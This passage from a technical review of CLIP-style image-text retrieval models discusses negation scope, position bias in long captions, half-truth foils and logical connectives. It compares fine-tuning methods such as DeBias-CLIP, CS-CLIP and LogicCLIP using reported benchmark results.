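Koishigarina and colleagues then added a single matrix *A* to CLIP's score and left both encoders unchanged:

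$$s_A(I,T)=v^{\top}A\,t$$

They trained the matrix contrastively, with swapped captions as negative examples, and accuracy on CLEVR rose from 58% to 95%. The cosine similarity between the weights that the text and image classifiers used to identify the same colour on the same object rose from 0.20 to 0.75. Before training, the text and image vectors both encoded which colour belonged to which shape, but they did so in different directions, so the dot product could not match them.

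The gain was smaller on photographs. A matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped-word foils from 62% to 74%, nearly the same as NegCLIP's 75%. The matrix has 262,000 trained parameters, while NegCLIP has 151 million. However, ordinary fine-tuning on COCO without foils already reached 71% on that test. A matrix trained on CC3M, a set of web captions, reached only 68%.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) argue in a follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, that CLIP combines colours and shapes into a vector in such a complicated way that its two encoders probably can't learn a shared method that works for new combinations. They therefore see the problem as more than a misalignment between two sets of directions. Small transformers that they trained from scratch did learn a simpler method, provided the training data covered enough combinations.

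Koishigarina and colleagues did not study negation, so none of this shows that a matrix could repair it. An image vector can record that a cube is red because the color is visible, but a picture of a kitchen has no visible feature that corresponds to a missing fridge.

### Which object the "no" applies to

"A kitchen with no fridge" and "a fridge with no kitchen" contain the same words, but the "no" applies to a different object in each. The part of a sentence that a negation applies to is the negation's *scope*. A classifier that only separates negated captions from plain ones should label both "negated", so its 99% accuracy doesn't show that the encoder represents scope.

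Steering also pushes both queries in the same direction, so if it removes the fridges from one set of results and the kitchens from the other, the hidden states may already distinguish the two queries. Alternatively, the direction may favour emptier pictures, which lack most of the things a query could exclude. Testing pairs of queries with the objects swapped would help show which explanation is right.

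One check by Alshehri and colleagues gives some evidence that the encoder represents the scope of a negation. They ranked images for one object using the remainder from a different object's negated query, for example using the remainder from "not a dog" to find images without cats. The share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 65% to 51%, about chance. The remainder's contribution to the ranking is therefore specific to the negated object, even though the remainders for different objects point in similar directions. However, each query named only one object, so the encoder had no second object to confuse it with.

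They also tested pairs of captions with three or four objects in which only the position of the negation changes, such as "a cat and a dog and no bird" and "no cat and a dog and a bird". A model that detected the objects and the "no", but not which object the "no" applied to, would be right half the time. CLIP chose the right caption for 73.8% of 145 examples, so its text vector probably contains some information about which object is negated. A general tendency to give lower scores to captions that begin with "no" could also have helped. The test compares two captions for one image, so a good score doesn't mean that CLIP would rank images correctly for either caption.

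Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, found the same bias in models that match text with audio, where a search for rain without thunder can return a recording with thunder. They also tested scope by moving the negation from one sound to another within a query. Across five versions of CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, the original and changed queries had an average similarity of 0.70. Replacing one of the sounds with another gave a lower similarity of 0.58. The text vector therefore depends more on which sounds a query mentions than on which one it excludes.

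Kuan and Lee then compared 1,000 pairs of recordings that differed only in whether they contained a particular sound. The recording with the sound scored 0.072 higher on average when the query asked for it, and still scored 0.018 higher when the query excluded it. Adding "no" therefore removed three-quarters of the difference but did not reverse it, much as "not" shifts CLIP's scores in the right direction without changing which image scores highest. Subtracting a fraction of the excluded sound's vector from the query's vector raised Recall@5 by only 1.2 and 1.7 points on two audio collections.

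If CLIP does work out scope, it may do so in the early layers. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that these layers learned negation better than the later ones during fine-tuning. It suggests that they represent sentence structure in more detail, which the encoder needs to identify what a negation applies to. This fits the tracing results, in which the negation stays at its own position until layer 3, so the words that follow can draw on it directly up to that point. But the link to scope is only a hypothesis, and how well the layers learned negation during fine-tuning doesn't show what they represented before it.

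*Not Just What's There* (2026) describes a method that leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a module to extract the negated content from CLIP's text embedding. If a classifier detects a negation in the query, the system lowers each image's score according to how closely the image matches that content. For "a kitchen with no fridge", the penalty should fall on images with fridges. If the embedding didn't record which object the "no" applied to, the system couldn't reliably avoid penalising kitchens instead.

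## Clauses that come late in a long description

The experiments on "no" used short sentences. In a paragraph, a clause can also lose its effect because it comes late, whether or not it contains a negation. The text may exceed the model's token limit, so the encoder never receives the clause, or the encoder may receive it but the vector may barely change. Training captions can make this worse, because long captions usually open with a sentence that summarises the picture. If a model can match this sentence to the image, using the rest of the caption does little to improve its performance in training.

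### Text beyond the token limit

CLIP accepts 77 tokens and SigLIP accepts 64. *TULIP* (Najdenkoska, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2024) explains that CLIP discards any text after the first 77 tokens. Lavoie and colleagues put the limit at about three or four sentences. DOCCI captions average 141.5 tokens, so CLIP misses nearly half of an average caption and SigLIP misses more than half.

A clause beyond the token limit has no effect. If the last clause of the whiteboard query starts at token 80, "there is no text" and "there is text" produce the same vector, and each image gets the same score for both. Better training on negation can't change this. A user can easily find the problem by counting tokens and avoid it by shortening the description or moving the clause forward.

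### How much of the text CLIP uses

In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much CLIP gains from longer text within its input limit. They collected 200 similar pictures of city scenes, had GPT-4V write a long caption for each, and measured Recall@1 as they gave CLIP more of each caption. Recall grew quickly up to about 20 tokens and slowly after that. They concluded that CLIP's effective text length is no more than 20 tokens.

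That figure is too strict as a cutoff. If a caption puts its most useful information first, recall will grow more slowly as words are added, even for a model that uses every word. Lavoie and colleagues also found that CLIP uses text after the opening sentence, which takes up about 25 tokens in DOCCI. They had CLIP match images to captions cut to either the first two sentences or only the first. Leaving out the second sentence lowered Recall@1 by 9.5 points on DOCCI and by 21.5 points on Urban1k, a set of 1,000 city scenes. The loss was probably larger on Urban1k because many street scenes have similar opening sentences, so the model needs the second one to tell them apart.

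### Raising the limit

CLIP's limit comes from its *position embeddings*. A transformer by itself treats its input as an unordered set of tokens, so CLIP adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. It has 77 of these vectors, and the later ones got little training because most training captions were short.

Zhang and colleagues created more positions by stretching the existing ones. They kept the first 20 vectors unchanged, because short captions had trained them well, and spread the other 57 over four times as many positions. *FineLIP* (2025), which uses the same method, gives the total as 20 + 57 × 4 = 248. If *P* is the original list of vectors and *P\** the stretched one, the vector for a new position *n* above 20 is

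$$P^{*}(n)=(1-a)\,P(m)+a\,P(m+1),\qquad m+a=20+\frac{n-20}{4}$$

Here *m* is a whole number and *a* is a fraction between 0 and 1. Position 101, for example, corresponds to 40.25 on the old scale, so its vector is three-quarters of the old vector for position 40 plus a quarter of the one for position 41.

Keeping the first 20 positions unstretched matters for short queries. When Lavoie and colleagues stretched all of SigLIP 2's positions instead, Recall@1 on Flickr30k fell from 43.6% to 28.3%, while recall on long captions hardly changed.

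The stretched model still has to learn to use the new positions. Zhang and colleagues found that simply stretching all the positions and fine-tuning on long captions lowered CLIP's Recall@1 on COCO by 14.4 points and its accuracy on ImageNet by 13.1. They attribute part of the damage to image vectors that try to cover every detail and no longer match short captions well. To prevent this, they trained Long-CLIP on two tasks at once, using about a million images from ShareGPT4V, a collection with long machine-written captions:

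- match each image's full vector to its long caption
- match a simplified version of the vector to a short summary of the picture

Principal component analysis simplified the image vectors by keeping only the top 32 directions in each batch. This should keep the main content of the picture and drop the finer details, so one image vector can serve both short and long queries.

TULIP replaces the fixed list of positions with rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on each token's position. The comparison between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, so the model can accept a text of any length. Najdenkoska and colleagues first trained the new text encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's vectors for captions within the old limit, then fine-tuned the whole model on a million images with long captions, using a second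 loss for short captions.

Long-CLIP and TULIP both improved retrieval with long descriptions. In Lavoie and colleagues' comparison of models with CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 design, Recall@1 for text queries on DOCCI was 63.0% for CLIP, 78.6% for Long-CLIP and 79.1% for TULIP. These scores don't show whether a late clause affects retrieval as much as an early one, because almost every caption begins with a summary sentence.

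### Moving the same words to a later position

Lavoie and colleagues tested the effect of position in several ways. In the simplest test, they took the first two sentences of each DOCCI caption and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. This sentence is true of every image, so it doesn't help identify the right one, but adding it lowered recall for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Without the extra sentences, the two SigLIP models did better than the CLIP models, but they lost this advantage as the number of copies increased.

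Truncation may explain a little of this. The two sentences average 43.8 tokens for SigLIP, and five copies of the added sentence add about 25, which puts the average text slightly over the 64-token limit. But SigLIP's recall already dropped sharply with one or two copies, when most texts would still have fit.

The researchers then swapped the two sentences. This lowered Recall@1 for all four models when they searched for the DOCCI caption that matched an image, and SigLIP 2 lost the most, at 8.5 points. For the SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the benefit of having a second sentence. But on Urban1k, it changed the original CLIP's recall by only +0.1 points for text queries and −1.3 for image queries.

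Long-CLIP showed the same weakness with full captions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of DOCCI captions lowered its Recall@1 for text queries by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1. Deleting the first sentence, which summarizes the image, also removes information, so even a model that used every position equally well would probably do worse. The swap keeps all the words, so only the 9.7-point drop can be attributed to order. Some of that drop may still come from reduced clarity, for example when a sentence about "the tail of the cat" appears before any other mention of a cat.

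Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, isolated the effect of position more strictly. They split each Urban1k caption into six segments, replaced all but one with blank padding tokens, and tested the remaining segment in each of the six positions. Long-CLIP's recall was highest when the segment came first, whichever segment was kept. When the caption's original opening segment was kept, Recall@1 fell from 58.1% at the start of the text to 27.8% at the end.

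Wu and Albreiki also trained a version of Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences in random order. The same move lowered that version's recall by 19.9 points, from 58.1% to 38.2%, so shuffling the training captions made the drop about a third smaller. Much of the remaining drop may come from CLIP's original training, which both versions started from.

On this test, TULIP looked far worse than Long-CLIP. Moving the opening segment from first to third place lowered TULIP's Recall@1 from 66% to 6.5% and Long-CLIP's from 58.2% to 48.5%. But ordinary searches don't use text made mostly of padding, and the padding, rather than the change in position, may have caused TULIP's larger drop. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped real sentences, the large version of TULIP lost 7.3 points and the large Long-CLIP lost 8.7. Relative positions therefore don't remove the preference for early text, but they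 don't seem to make it much worse in normal descriptions.

Attention weights fit these results. In Long-CLIP, the end-of-text token gives most attention to the first few words and steadily less to later ones. In *OneLIP*, Pan, Song and Yang independently report the same pattern in several long-text versions of CLIP. They also report that recall stops improving as texts get longer. When Lavoie and colleagues moved the summary to fourth place, the positions it now occupied received more attention than before, though the first few words still received the most. Both the content of a sentence and its position seem to matter.

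### The first object in a list

Even in a short text, the object mentioned first can dominate the vector. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) used captions that list two to five of 72 everyday objects, joined by "and". They compared each caption's vector with the vectors of single-object captions and recorded which of the listed objects came closest. The table gives the percentages for lists of four. If all four objects had equal influence, each would come closest 25% of the time.

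| Model | First object closest | Fourth object closest |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP | 58.1 | 9.7 |
| NegCLIP | 51.6 | 4.6 |
| Sentence-BERT (trained only on text) | 29.0 | 33.6 |

The effect was weaker for CLIP in ordinary COCO captions. The first object came closest 35% of the time, and the next three each did so 20% to 22% of the time, with no steady decline.

Abbasi and colleagues trace the bias to CLIP's training pairs. Image encoders give more weight to large objects, and in a sample of 200,000 pairs from the web collection LAION, captions usually mentioned the largest object early. Contrastive training could therefore teach the text encoder to favour whatever comes first. Consistent with this, the bias grew as a model's training progressed from 2 billion to 10 billion examples. This evidence is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train a model on captions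 that mention large objects last. The rule that a token in CLIP can draw only on earlier tokens doesn't fully explain the bias, because a CLIP model whose text encoder has no such rule still favoured the first object over the fourth, by 44% to 14%.

A caption's vector can retain information about an object that has little influence on similarity. Abbasi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name the object in each position from the caption's vector. For the same CLIP model and lists of four, the classifiers were right 88% of the time for the first object, 24% for the second, 28% for the third and 50% for the last. The vector held more recoverable information about the last object than about the middle two, even though the last had the least influence on similarity. A detail in the middle of a list may therefore be harder for a later repair to recover than one at the end.

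The researchers also measured how the bias affects a model's ability to tell a true caption from a false one that names an object missing from the image. In the favourable version, the true caption began with the largest object and the false one began with the missing object. In the unfavourable version, these objects came last. On computer-generated scenes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 99.6% in the favourable version to 52.2% in the unfavourable one, about what it would get by guessing. NegCLIP's fell from 96.8% to 46.9%, so training on swapped words did not prevent the drop.

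On COCO photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.4%. Ignoring the last object can't fully explain this, because a model that did so should still be right about half the time. GPT-4o rewrote these captions, and differences in wording may have raised the false ones' scores. The test also changes the positions of the large object and the false one at the same time, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the false object's position alone.

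### DeBias-CLIP

Wu and Albreiki's result suggests that changing the order of training captions helps but isn't enough. Lavoie and colleagues went further with DeBias-CLIP, which keeps Long-CLIP's design and changes only its training captions. Long-CLIP uses the first sentence of each long caption as its short caption. Because both captions contain that sentence, a model can match images to either one while learning little from the rest of the long caption. On DOCCI, Long-CLIP gave the correct images a higher average score with the summary alone (0.320) than with the full caption (0.308).

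DeBias-CLIP still trains on the full caption but builds the short one differently. Suppose the full caption is "A man is giving a lesson in a bright room. He stands at a whiteboard. He is holding a green marker. There is no text on the board." The procedure has three steps:

1. Drop the first sentence, which summarises the picture.
2. Pick a random number of the remaining sentences, in any order, such as "There is no text on the board. He stands at a whiteboard."
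3. Put a random number of blank padding tokens in front, so that these sentences land on later positions.

Without the summary, the model has to match the image using details that usually come late, and the padding trains the later position vectors. The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses for the short and full captions. A weight of 0.1 on the short-caption loss gave the best balance between short and long searches, and results got worse when the weight exceeded 0.25.

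The table compares models the size of the larger CLIP. The first four columns of numbers give Recall@1 for text queries, in percent. The last two give the change in points on DOCCI after the researchers swapped the first and fourth sentences or deleted the first. SmartCLIP, another long-text model, trains on captions cut off after a random number of sentences, so its training text always includes the summary.

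| Model | Urban1k | DOCCI | COCO | Flickr30k | Swapped | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.1 | 63.0 | 35.4 | 28.0 | – | – |
| Long-CLIP | 86.0 | 78.6 | 46.3 | 41.2 | −8.7 | −18.3 |
| TULIP | 91.1 | 79.1 | 46.1 | 41.6 | −7.3 | −16.1 |
| SmartCLIP | 90.1 | 82.5 | 48.5 | 43.8 | −6.9 | −15.9 |
| FineLIP | 93.9 | 84.4 | 46.2 | 42.4 | – | – |
| DeBias-CLIP | 95.2 | 85.6 | 48.1 | 43.9 | −2.0 | −12.1 |

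DeBias-CLIP has the highest recall on both sets of long captions and is about level with SmartCLIP on short ones. Its advantage is clearest on reordered text, where it lost 2.0 points and Long-CLIP lost 8.7. FineLIP comes close on long captions, but Lavoie and colleagues object that its extra search-time module requires the true pairs in advance.

Part of DeBias-CLIP's lead over Long-CLIP comes from training for three passes through the data instead of one. With one pass each, the smaller DeBias-CLIP still led by 7.0 points on DOCCI and 10.6 on Urban1k.

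Lavoie and colleagues also added the changes one at a time to the smaller model. The table gives Recall@1 for text queries.

| Training | COCO | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 40.4 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| With three passes instead of one | 40.6 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| Also dropping the summary | 42.2 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| Also sampling sentences | 41.9 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| Also padding the front | 43.0 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

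Dropping the summary produced nearly all of the remaining gain on long captions. It also helped SmartCLIP, whose Recall@1 on Urban1k rose from 87.4% to 92.5% when it trained on full captions without their first sentence. Padding mainly helped with short captions and slightly lowered recall on DOCCI. All these scores come from captions in their normal order, so they don't show which changes made the model less sensitive to position.

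DeBias-CLIP training worked less well on newer encoders. After the training, swapping the first and fourth sentences still lowered SigLIP's score by 6.1 points and SigLIP 2's by 6.5, compared with 3.5 for the CLIP model of the same size. This matters because SigLIP 2's text encoder is in common use today.

Changing how the encoder summarises the text did not help. Lavoie and colleagues tried averaging all the tokens' hidden states instead of using only the end-of-text token, so that every word would contribute directly to the vector. Long-CLIP then lost 11.0 points when they swapped the sentences, up from 10.4. Apparently, either the hidden states of later words already carry less useful information, or the average still gives too much weight to the early ones.

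### Training on paragraphs

In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (August 2026), Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues tested whether longer training text is enough without changing the model's token positions. They used BLIP as a dual encoder because its text encoder already accepts up to 512 tokens. They trained only the text side, so differences between their versions come from the training text.

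Alibaba's Qwen2-VL wrote new text for 500,000 web images, including a paragraph of three to six sentences for each. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision scored each paragraph from 0 to 10 for accuracy, and Qwen2-VL rewrote those that scored below 5, up to three times. The table gives Recall@1 for text queries, in percent. The researchers searched all of DOCCI and the 118,000 COCO training images, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables.

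| Model or training text | DOCCI | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, no further training | 48.1 | 27.6 |
| Original caption | 35.0 | 20.7 |
| Original and five new captions | 26.2 | 21.2 |
| Paragraph | 68.1 | 22.9 |
| Original caption and paragraph | 67.7 | 21.2 |
| Long-CLIP, large | 65.9 | 18.1 |

Training BLIP on paragraphs raised its recall on DOCCI by 20 points. Training it on short captions lowered recall, and adding five extra captions lowered it further. More text about an image evidently doesn't help with long queries if it comes in short pieces. All the retrained versions did worse than the original BLIP on COCO, which the researchers think is because the new text vectors no longer line up as well with the unchanged image vectors.

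Ghazanfari and colleagues also ran a test like the one Zhang and colleagues had used to estimate CLIP's effective length, cutting descriptions off at between 20 and 128 tokens. Recall for the models trained on paragraphs kept rising up to 128 tokens. For those trained only on captions, it levelled off at 40 to 60 tokens on DOCCI, and some then lost 5 to 10 points as the text got longer. Late text can therefore lower recall as well as go unused, even when it is accurate. The results also show that effective length depends heavily on the training text and is not a fixed property of the encoder.

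The study didn't reorder any sentences, so it can't rule out that a model trained on paragraphs still favours the beginning. A description cut off at 128 tokens contains more information than one cut off at 60, and recall could rise for that reason even if the model gives the later words less weight.

The researchers also tried adding false captions as hard negatives, and they call the effect catastrophic when only the text encoder is trained. The evidence for text queries is mixed. Adding one false caption to a version trained on two true ones lowered recall on DOCCI only from 30.5% to 28.7%. In a separate series, recall was 33.8% with one new true caption, 25.3% with one false caption and 17.0% with five false captions. Qwen2-VL also wrote the false captions, and the researchers don't describe checking that they were false, so some of the harm could come from penalising true descriptions.

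### Late negations and qualifiers

None of these studies measured whether a model uses a negation or qualifier near the end of a long description. They tested retrieval with whole captions, in which many other details also help identify the right image. Lavoie and colleagues show a few searches in which DeBias-CLIP found the right picture and Long-CLIP didn't. The deciding details included the colour of a cat's paws and three oil containers, but these are selected examples and contain no decisive negation. Abbasi and colleagues' test with a false object at the end comes closer to measuring this, but that object is a plain noun.

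DeBias-CLIP's 85.6% on DOCCI therefore doesn't show that it would choose the blank whiteboard over the one with handwriting when "there is no text" comes last. Its training may not teach this either. Kamath and colleagues found that long captions don't necessarily contain more negations. Even if the training procedure picks "There is no text on the board" as the whole short caption, the word "board" alone will usually be enough to identify the right image in a random batch.

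A test would need pairs of near-identical images and descriptions that put the same clause early or late, worded once as "there is text" and once as "there is no text". If the clause changed the scores less when it came late, in both wordings, position would be the cause. If "there is no text" raised the score of the handwritten board in either position, the cause would be affirmation bias. NegBench already places its negations either before or after a caption, so scoring the two positions separately would be a start, although its captions are short.

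Until someone runs such a test, moving a decisive clause to the front is a sensible fix only when the clause describes what is in the picture. Moving a negation to the front could backfire. A query that opens with "no text" mentions text first, so a model with both first-object bias and affirmation bias might rank the handwritten board even higher. "A blank whiteboard" doesn't name the unwanted object, so it can safely come first.

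## Wrong details that raise the score

A late clause tends to have too little effect on the score, and some clauses move the score in the wrong direction. Adding a false detail to a true description can raise its score. For a photograph of a man in front of a whiteboard, "a man" is true and "a man behind a whiteboard" is false, yet a CLIP-style model may well score the second text higher. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, call a true description with one false detail added a *half-truth*.

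### The half-truth test

Kargi and colleagues used a language model to split captions from COCO and CC3M into two kinds of unit. An *entity unit* is a noun phrase with its qualifiers, such as "three dogs" or "a brown horse". A *relation unit* links two entities, as in "person riding horse". The language model then wrote foils that each changed one thing in a unit. Entity foils changed the object or one of its attributes. Relation foils changed the linking word ("on" became "under") or the order of the entities.

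The test takes one entity unit as the short true text *A*, then adds "and" plus the foil of another unit to make the half-truth $A^-$. The model passes if the false addition lowers the score:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{HT}}=\Pr\left[s(I,A)>s(I,A^{-})\right]$$

Here *s* is the usual cosine similarity with the image *I*. Random scores would pass half the time.

The language model wrote the foils without seeing the images, so some were true by accident. To remove these, a multimodal model (Qwen3-VL) checked each foil against its image, and Claude Opus 5 reviewed the candidates and proposed replacements. The researchers then inspected the candidates and kept only additions they judged false. This left 1,437 comparisons, of which 757 add an entity and 680 add a relation.

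On the main COCO set of 509 comparisons, CLIP preferred the true short text to the text with a false detail added in only 34.0% of cases. The rate was 40.2% when the added detail was a false entity and 27.8% when it was a false relation. These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. The first version, from March, used a different set of comparisons, on which CLIP scored 40.6%. SigLIP 2 scored 54.6% on that earlier set, but it still preferred the false text in more than half of the comparisons that added a false relation.

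Relations are probably harder because every noun in a false relation matches something in the picture. The invented scores below are for the photograph of the man in front of the whiteboard. The wording is clumsy because the test joins units with "and".

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| A man | 0.220 |
| A man and a man in front of a whiteboard (true) | 0.262 |
| A man and a man behind a whiteboard (false) | 0.257 |

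The true addition raises the score by 0.042, mostly because the picture contains a whiteboard. Changing "in front of" to "behind" lowers the score by only 0.005, so the false text still scores 0.037 higher than the short one. An ordinary foil test would miss this failure because it compares only the two longer texts, which the model ranks correctly.

In a search, the same imbalance can favour the wrong image. If the query is "a man behind a whiteboard", the right photograph may show little more than his head above the board. A photograph of a man in front of the board shows him more clearly, so its score may gain more from "man" than it loses from "behind".

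### CS-CLIP

Kargi and colleagues' repair, CS-CLIP, fine-tunes CLIP on COCO with the same kinds of units and foils. The total loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NegCLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unit}},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

The first part is NegCLIP's loss on whole captions. The second applies to units sampled from each caption, two per caption in the final version. Leaving out the other units in the batch, the penalty for a true unit *u* with the foil $\tilde{u}$ is

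$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\gamma\,s(I,u))}{\exp(\gamma\,s(I,u))+\exp(\gamma\,s(I,\tilde{u}))}$$

The penalty is close to zero once the foil scores clearly lower than the true unit. At search time, CS-CLIP works like any other dual encoder.

CS-CLIP gave the higher score to the true short text in 76.4% of the COCO comparisons, up from CLIP's 34.0%. On CC3M, its rate was 66.2%, slightly below the 67.5% of FSC-CLIP, another fine-tuned version of CLIP.

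A model could get a perfect score on this test simply by preferring short texts. Kargi and colleagues therefore added a third text, $A^+$, which extends the short one with a true detail, and counted how often the model ordered all three correctly:

$$s(I,A^{+})>s(I,A)>s(I,A^{-})$$

A model that always prefers the shorter text fails every time, and random scores would pass 16.7% of the time. The table gives percentages.

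| Model | COCO, all | COCO, entities | COCO, relations | CC3M, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.9 | 26.0 | 11.8 | 24.5 |
| NegCLIP | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23.9 | 29.1 |
| FSC-CLIP (trained on CC3M) | 24.2 | 36.2 | 12.2 | 26.8 |
| CS-CLIP | 58.2 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 42.2 |

CS-CLIP's improvement is therefore not just a preference for short texts, although it still gets the order wrong in 41.8% of the COCO cases. In 18.2% of cases (76.4 minus 58.2), adding the false detail lowered the score, but adding the true one didn't raise it. FSC-CLIP's small lead on CC3M looks much less impressive on this measure, because it seems to have come largely from lowering the score for true additions as well.

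Good foils seem to matter more to the method's success than splitting captions into short units. In the March version's tests, ordinary fine-tuning on COCO scored 36.9% on false relations, and adding units without foils scored 39.5%. Adding the foils raised this to 63.7%. In the October version, a control that put the foils into whole sentences reached 82.7% on relations, above CS-CLIP's 79.2%, though the control used a different batch size, so the comparison isn't exact. The foils also have to cover the kind of error being tested, since a version trained only on entity units scored 75.6% on false entities but 40.8% on false relations.

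Nobody checked the training foils by hand. Qwen3-VL labelled 246 of a sample of 1,000 as true of their images, so training sometimes penalised correct descriptions. This estimate is rough, especially for relations, where Qwen3-VL's labels matched human labels only 55.8% of the time.

The repair also lowered average accuracy on seven image classification datasets from 63.6% to 59.9%, a drop similar to that of other models fine-tuned on COCO. Both encoders have to change, so the operator of a photo archive would need to recompute every stored image vector. In the March tests, training the text encoder alone gave 41.9% on false relations, compared with 65.5% for training both.

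The half-truth test's main limitation for retrieval is that it compares texts for one image, while a search compares images for one text. On seven other benchmarks that include wrong images, Kargi and colleagues found that CS-CLIP picked the right image 39.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.6% for CLIP and 39.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on COCO. A gain of 42 points on half-truths thus came with a gain of about one point in picking the right image.

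The training also did little to help with negation or with linking colours to objects. CS-CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's multiple-choice questions rose only from 30.6% to 32.8%. On ColorSwap, where two captions exchange the colours of two objects, its accuracy at choosing the caption fell from 60.7% to 59.0%. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar result for another fine-tuned model, MACCO-CLIP, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by 26.9% on ARO's word-order test but by only 2.3% on its attribute test.

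### Training true details to raise the score

*HiMo-CLIP* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that adding true details to a description should raise its match score with the image. CLIP-style models often violate this requirement, as Long-CLIP did when it scored summaries above full captions.

HiMo-CLIP trains on a million images with long captions. For each batch, it simplifies the captions' vectors with principal component analysis, keeping enough directions to cover 90% of the variation. If $t_i$ is a caption's vector, $\bar{t}$ the average for the batch and *P* the matrix of the directions it keeps, the simplified vector is

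$$t'_i=P^{\top}P\,(t_i-\bar{t})+\bar{t}$$

The details that survive in the simplified vector depend on the batch. "Ford F250" might best distinguish a caption among pictures of many kinds of vehicle, while "tinted windows" might do so among similar trucks. The model then learns to match each image to both the full vector and the simplified one, with equal weight on the two losses. Wu and colleagues treat the simplified vector as a partial description, so they expect the full one to score higher, but nothing in the loss directly requires this.

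To measure the effect, they cut captions from three collections into two or three parts and added the parts back one at a time. A model passes if its score rises with each added part. They also had people divide 1,000 DOCCI captions into more parts, and calculated the correlation between the number of parts included and the score. The models in the table use CLIP's larger design.

| Model | Rises over two lengths (%) | Rises over three lengths (%) | Correlation |
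|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.5 | 35.2 | 0.43 |
| Long-CLIP | 35.0 | 36.6 | −0.55 |
| TULIP | 90.1 | 51.3 | 0.67 |
| FineLIP | 96.4 | 59.7 | 0.83 |
| HiMo-CLIP | 97.9 | 64.2 | 0.88 |

CLIP scores low over three lengths partly because of its token limit, which an average DOCCI caption exceeds even when cut to two-thirds of its length. Long-CLIP's first two figures are hard to reconcile, because a score that rises over three lengths would normally also rise over two.

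Most of HiMo-CLIP's advantage over CLIP comes from training on long captions. Training on the same captions with only the ordinary loss gave 91.0% over two lengths and a correlation of 0.69. Adding the simplified vectors raised these to 97.9% and 0.88, and raised Recall@1 for text queries on DOCCI from 83.0% to 84.4%.

All the sentences added in this test were true, so the results don't show whether HiMo-CLIP can reject a false detail. A model whose score rose with any plausible addition would do very well on this test and badly on half-truths. The best evidence that HiMo-CLIP handles details better comes from COLA, a set of 210 queries about several objects whose attributes vary. HiMo-CLIP scored 38.6% on COLA, compared with 27.6% for CLIP and 32.4% for Long-CLIP.

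### "And", "or", "except" and "because"

Some words change what a description claims without naming anything visible. *Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how little such words affect CLIP's score. "All the kids are happily running, including the boy on the left" scored 21.84 with a matching picture (scores here are multiplied by 100). Changing "happily" to "sadly" lowered the score by 3.62, but changing "including" to "except" raised it by 0.85.

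In another example, a man is holding "a spatula and a pan". Replacing "and" with "or" raised the score by 0.46, which Zhou and colleagues count as an error. That is doubtful, because the new description is still true in the usual logical sense of "or", which includes holding both.

The LogicBench benchmark has 51,360 image-text pairs in nine categories, including conjunction ("and"), disjunction ("or"), negation, comparison, cause and time. The researchers searched existing human-written captions for these structures. Five language models then wrote false versions, and human experts reviewed the results. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the true caption from four options, so guessing would score 25%. On everyday images, people scored 96.3%, the smaller CLIP 38.6% and the larger CLIP 36.9%. The best existing model, trained on NegFull, scored 60.0%.

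Averaged over the existing models, accuracy was lowest for time (31.2%) and cause (35.2%), higher for negation (41.5%), and highest for conjunction (49.3%) and inclusion (51.2%). The low scores for time and cause may be weak evidence about retrieval, since a single photograph often can't show what happened first or why. In one published example, the false caption says that it is raining because the road is slippery, which a reader can reject without seeing the picture.

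Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO captions that contain these structures, each with three false versions. Their model, LogicCLIP, combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}$$

The first loss is CLIP's usual one, and the second rewards the model for choosing the true caption from the four versions. The third trains a classifier to identify a caption's logical categories from its text vector. This should keep some information about words like "except" in the vector, but it doesn't teach the model which images such a caption fits.

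The smaller LogicCLIP scored 81.9% on the image questions, more than twice CLIP's score. Part of that gain may come from recognising how the false captions were written. In both the training data and the test, people wrote the true captions and the same five language models wrote the false ones. Udandarao and colleagues advised taking true and false examples from the same source to prevent this problem.

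The retrieval results support this suspicion. In retrieving images for captions with a logical structure, LogicCLIP's Recall@1 was 39.8%, up from CLIP's 27.9%. NegCLIP, which wasn't trained on connectives, reached 39.4%. LogicCLIP also gained 12 points on ordinary COCO captions, so most of its retrieval improvement probably comes from fine-tuning on COCO.

### Why the same image can win for both captions

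CS-CLIP and LogicCLIP both became much better at choosing between texts but did not improve as much at choosing between images. In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) explain why a model can be better at one task than the other. They used Winoground, which has 400 sets of two images and two captions. The two captions in each set use the same words, as in "a man behind a whiteboard" and "a whiteboard behind a man", an example written here for illustration.

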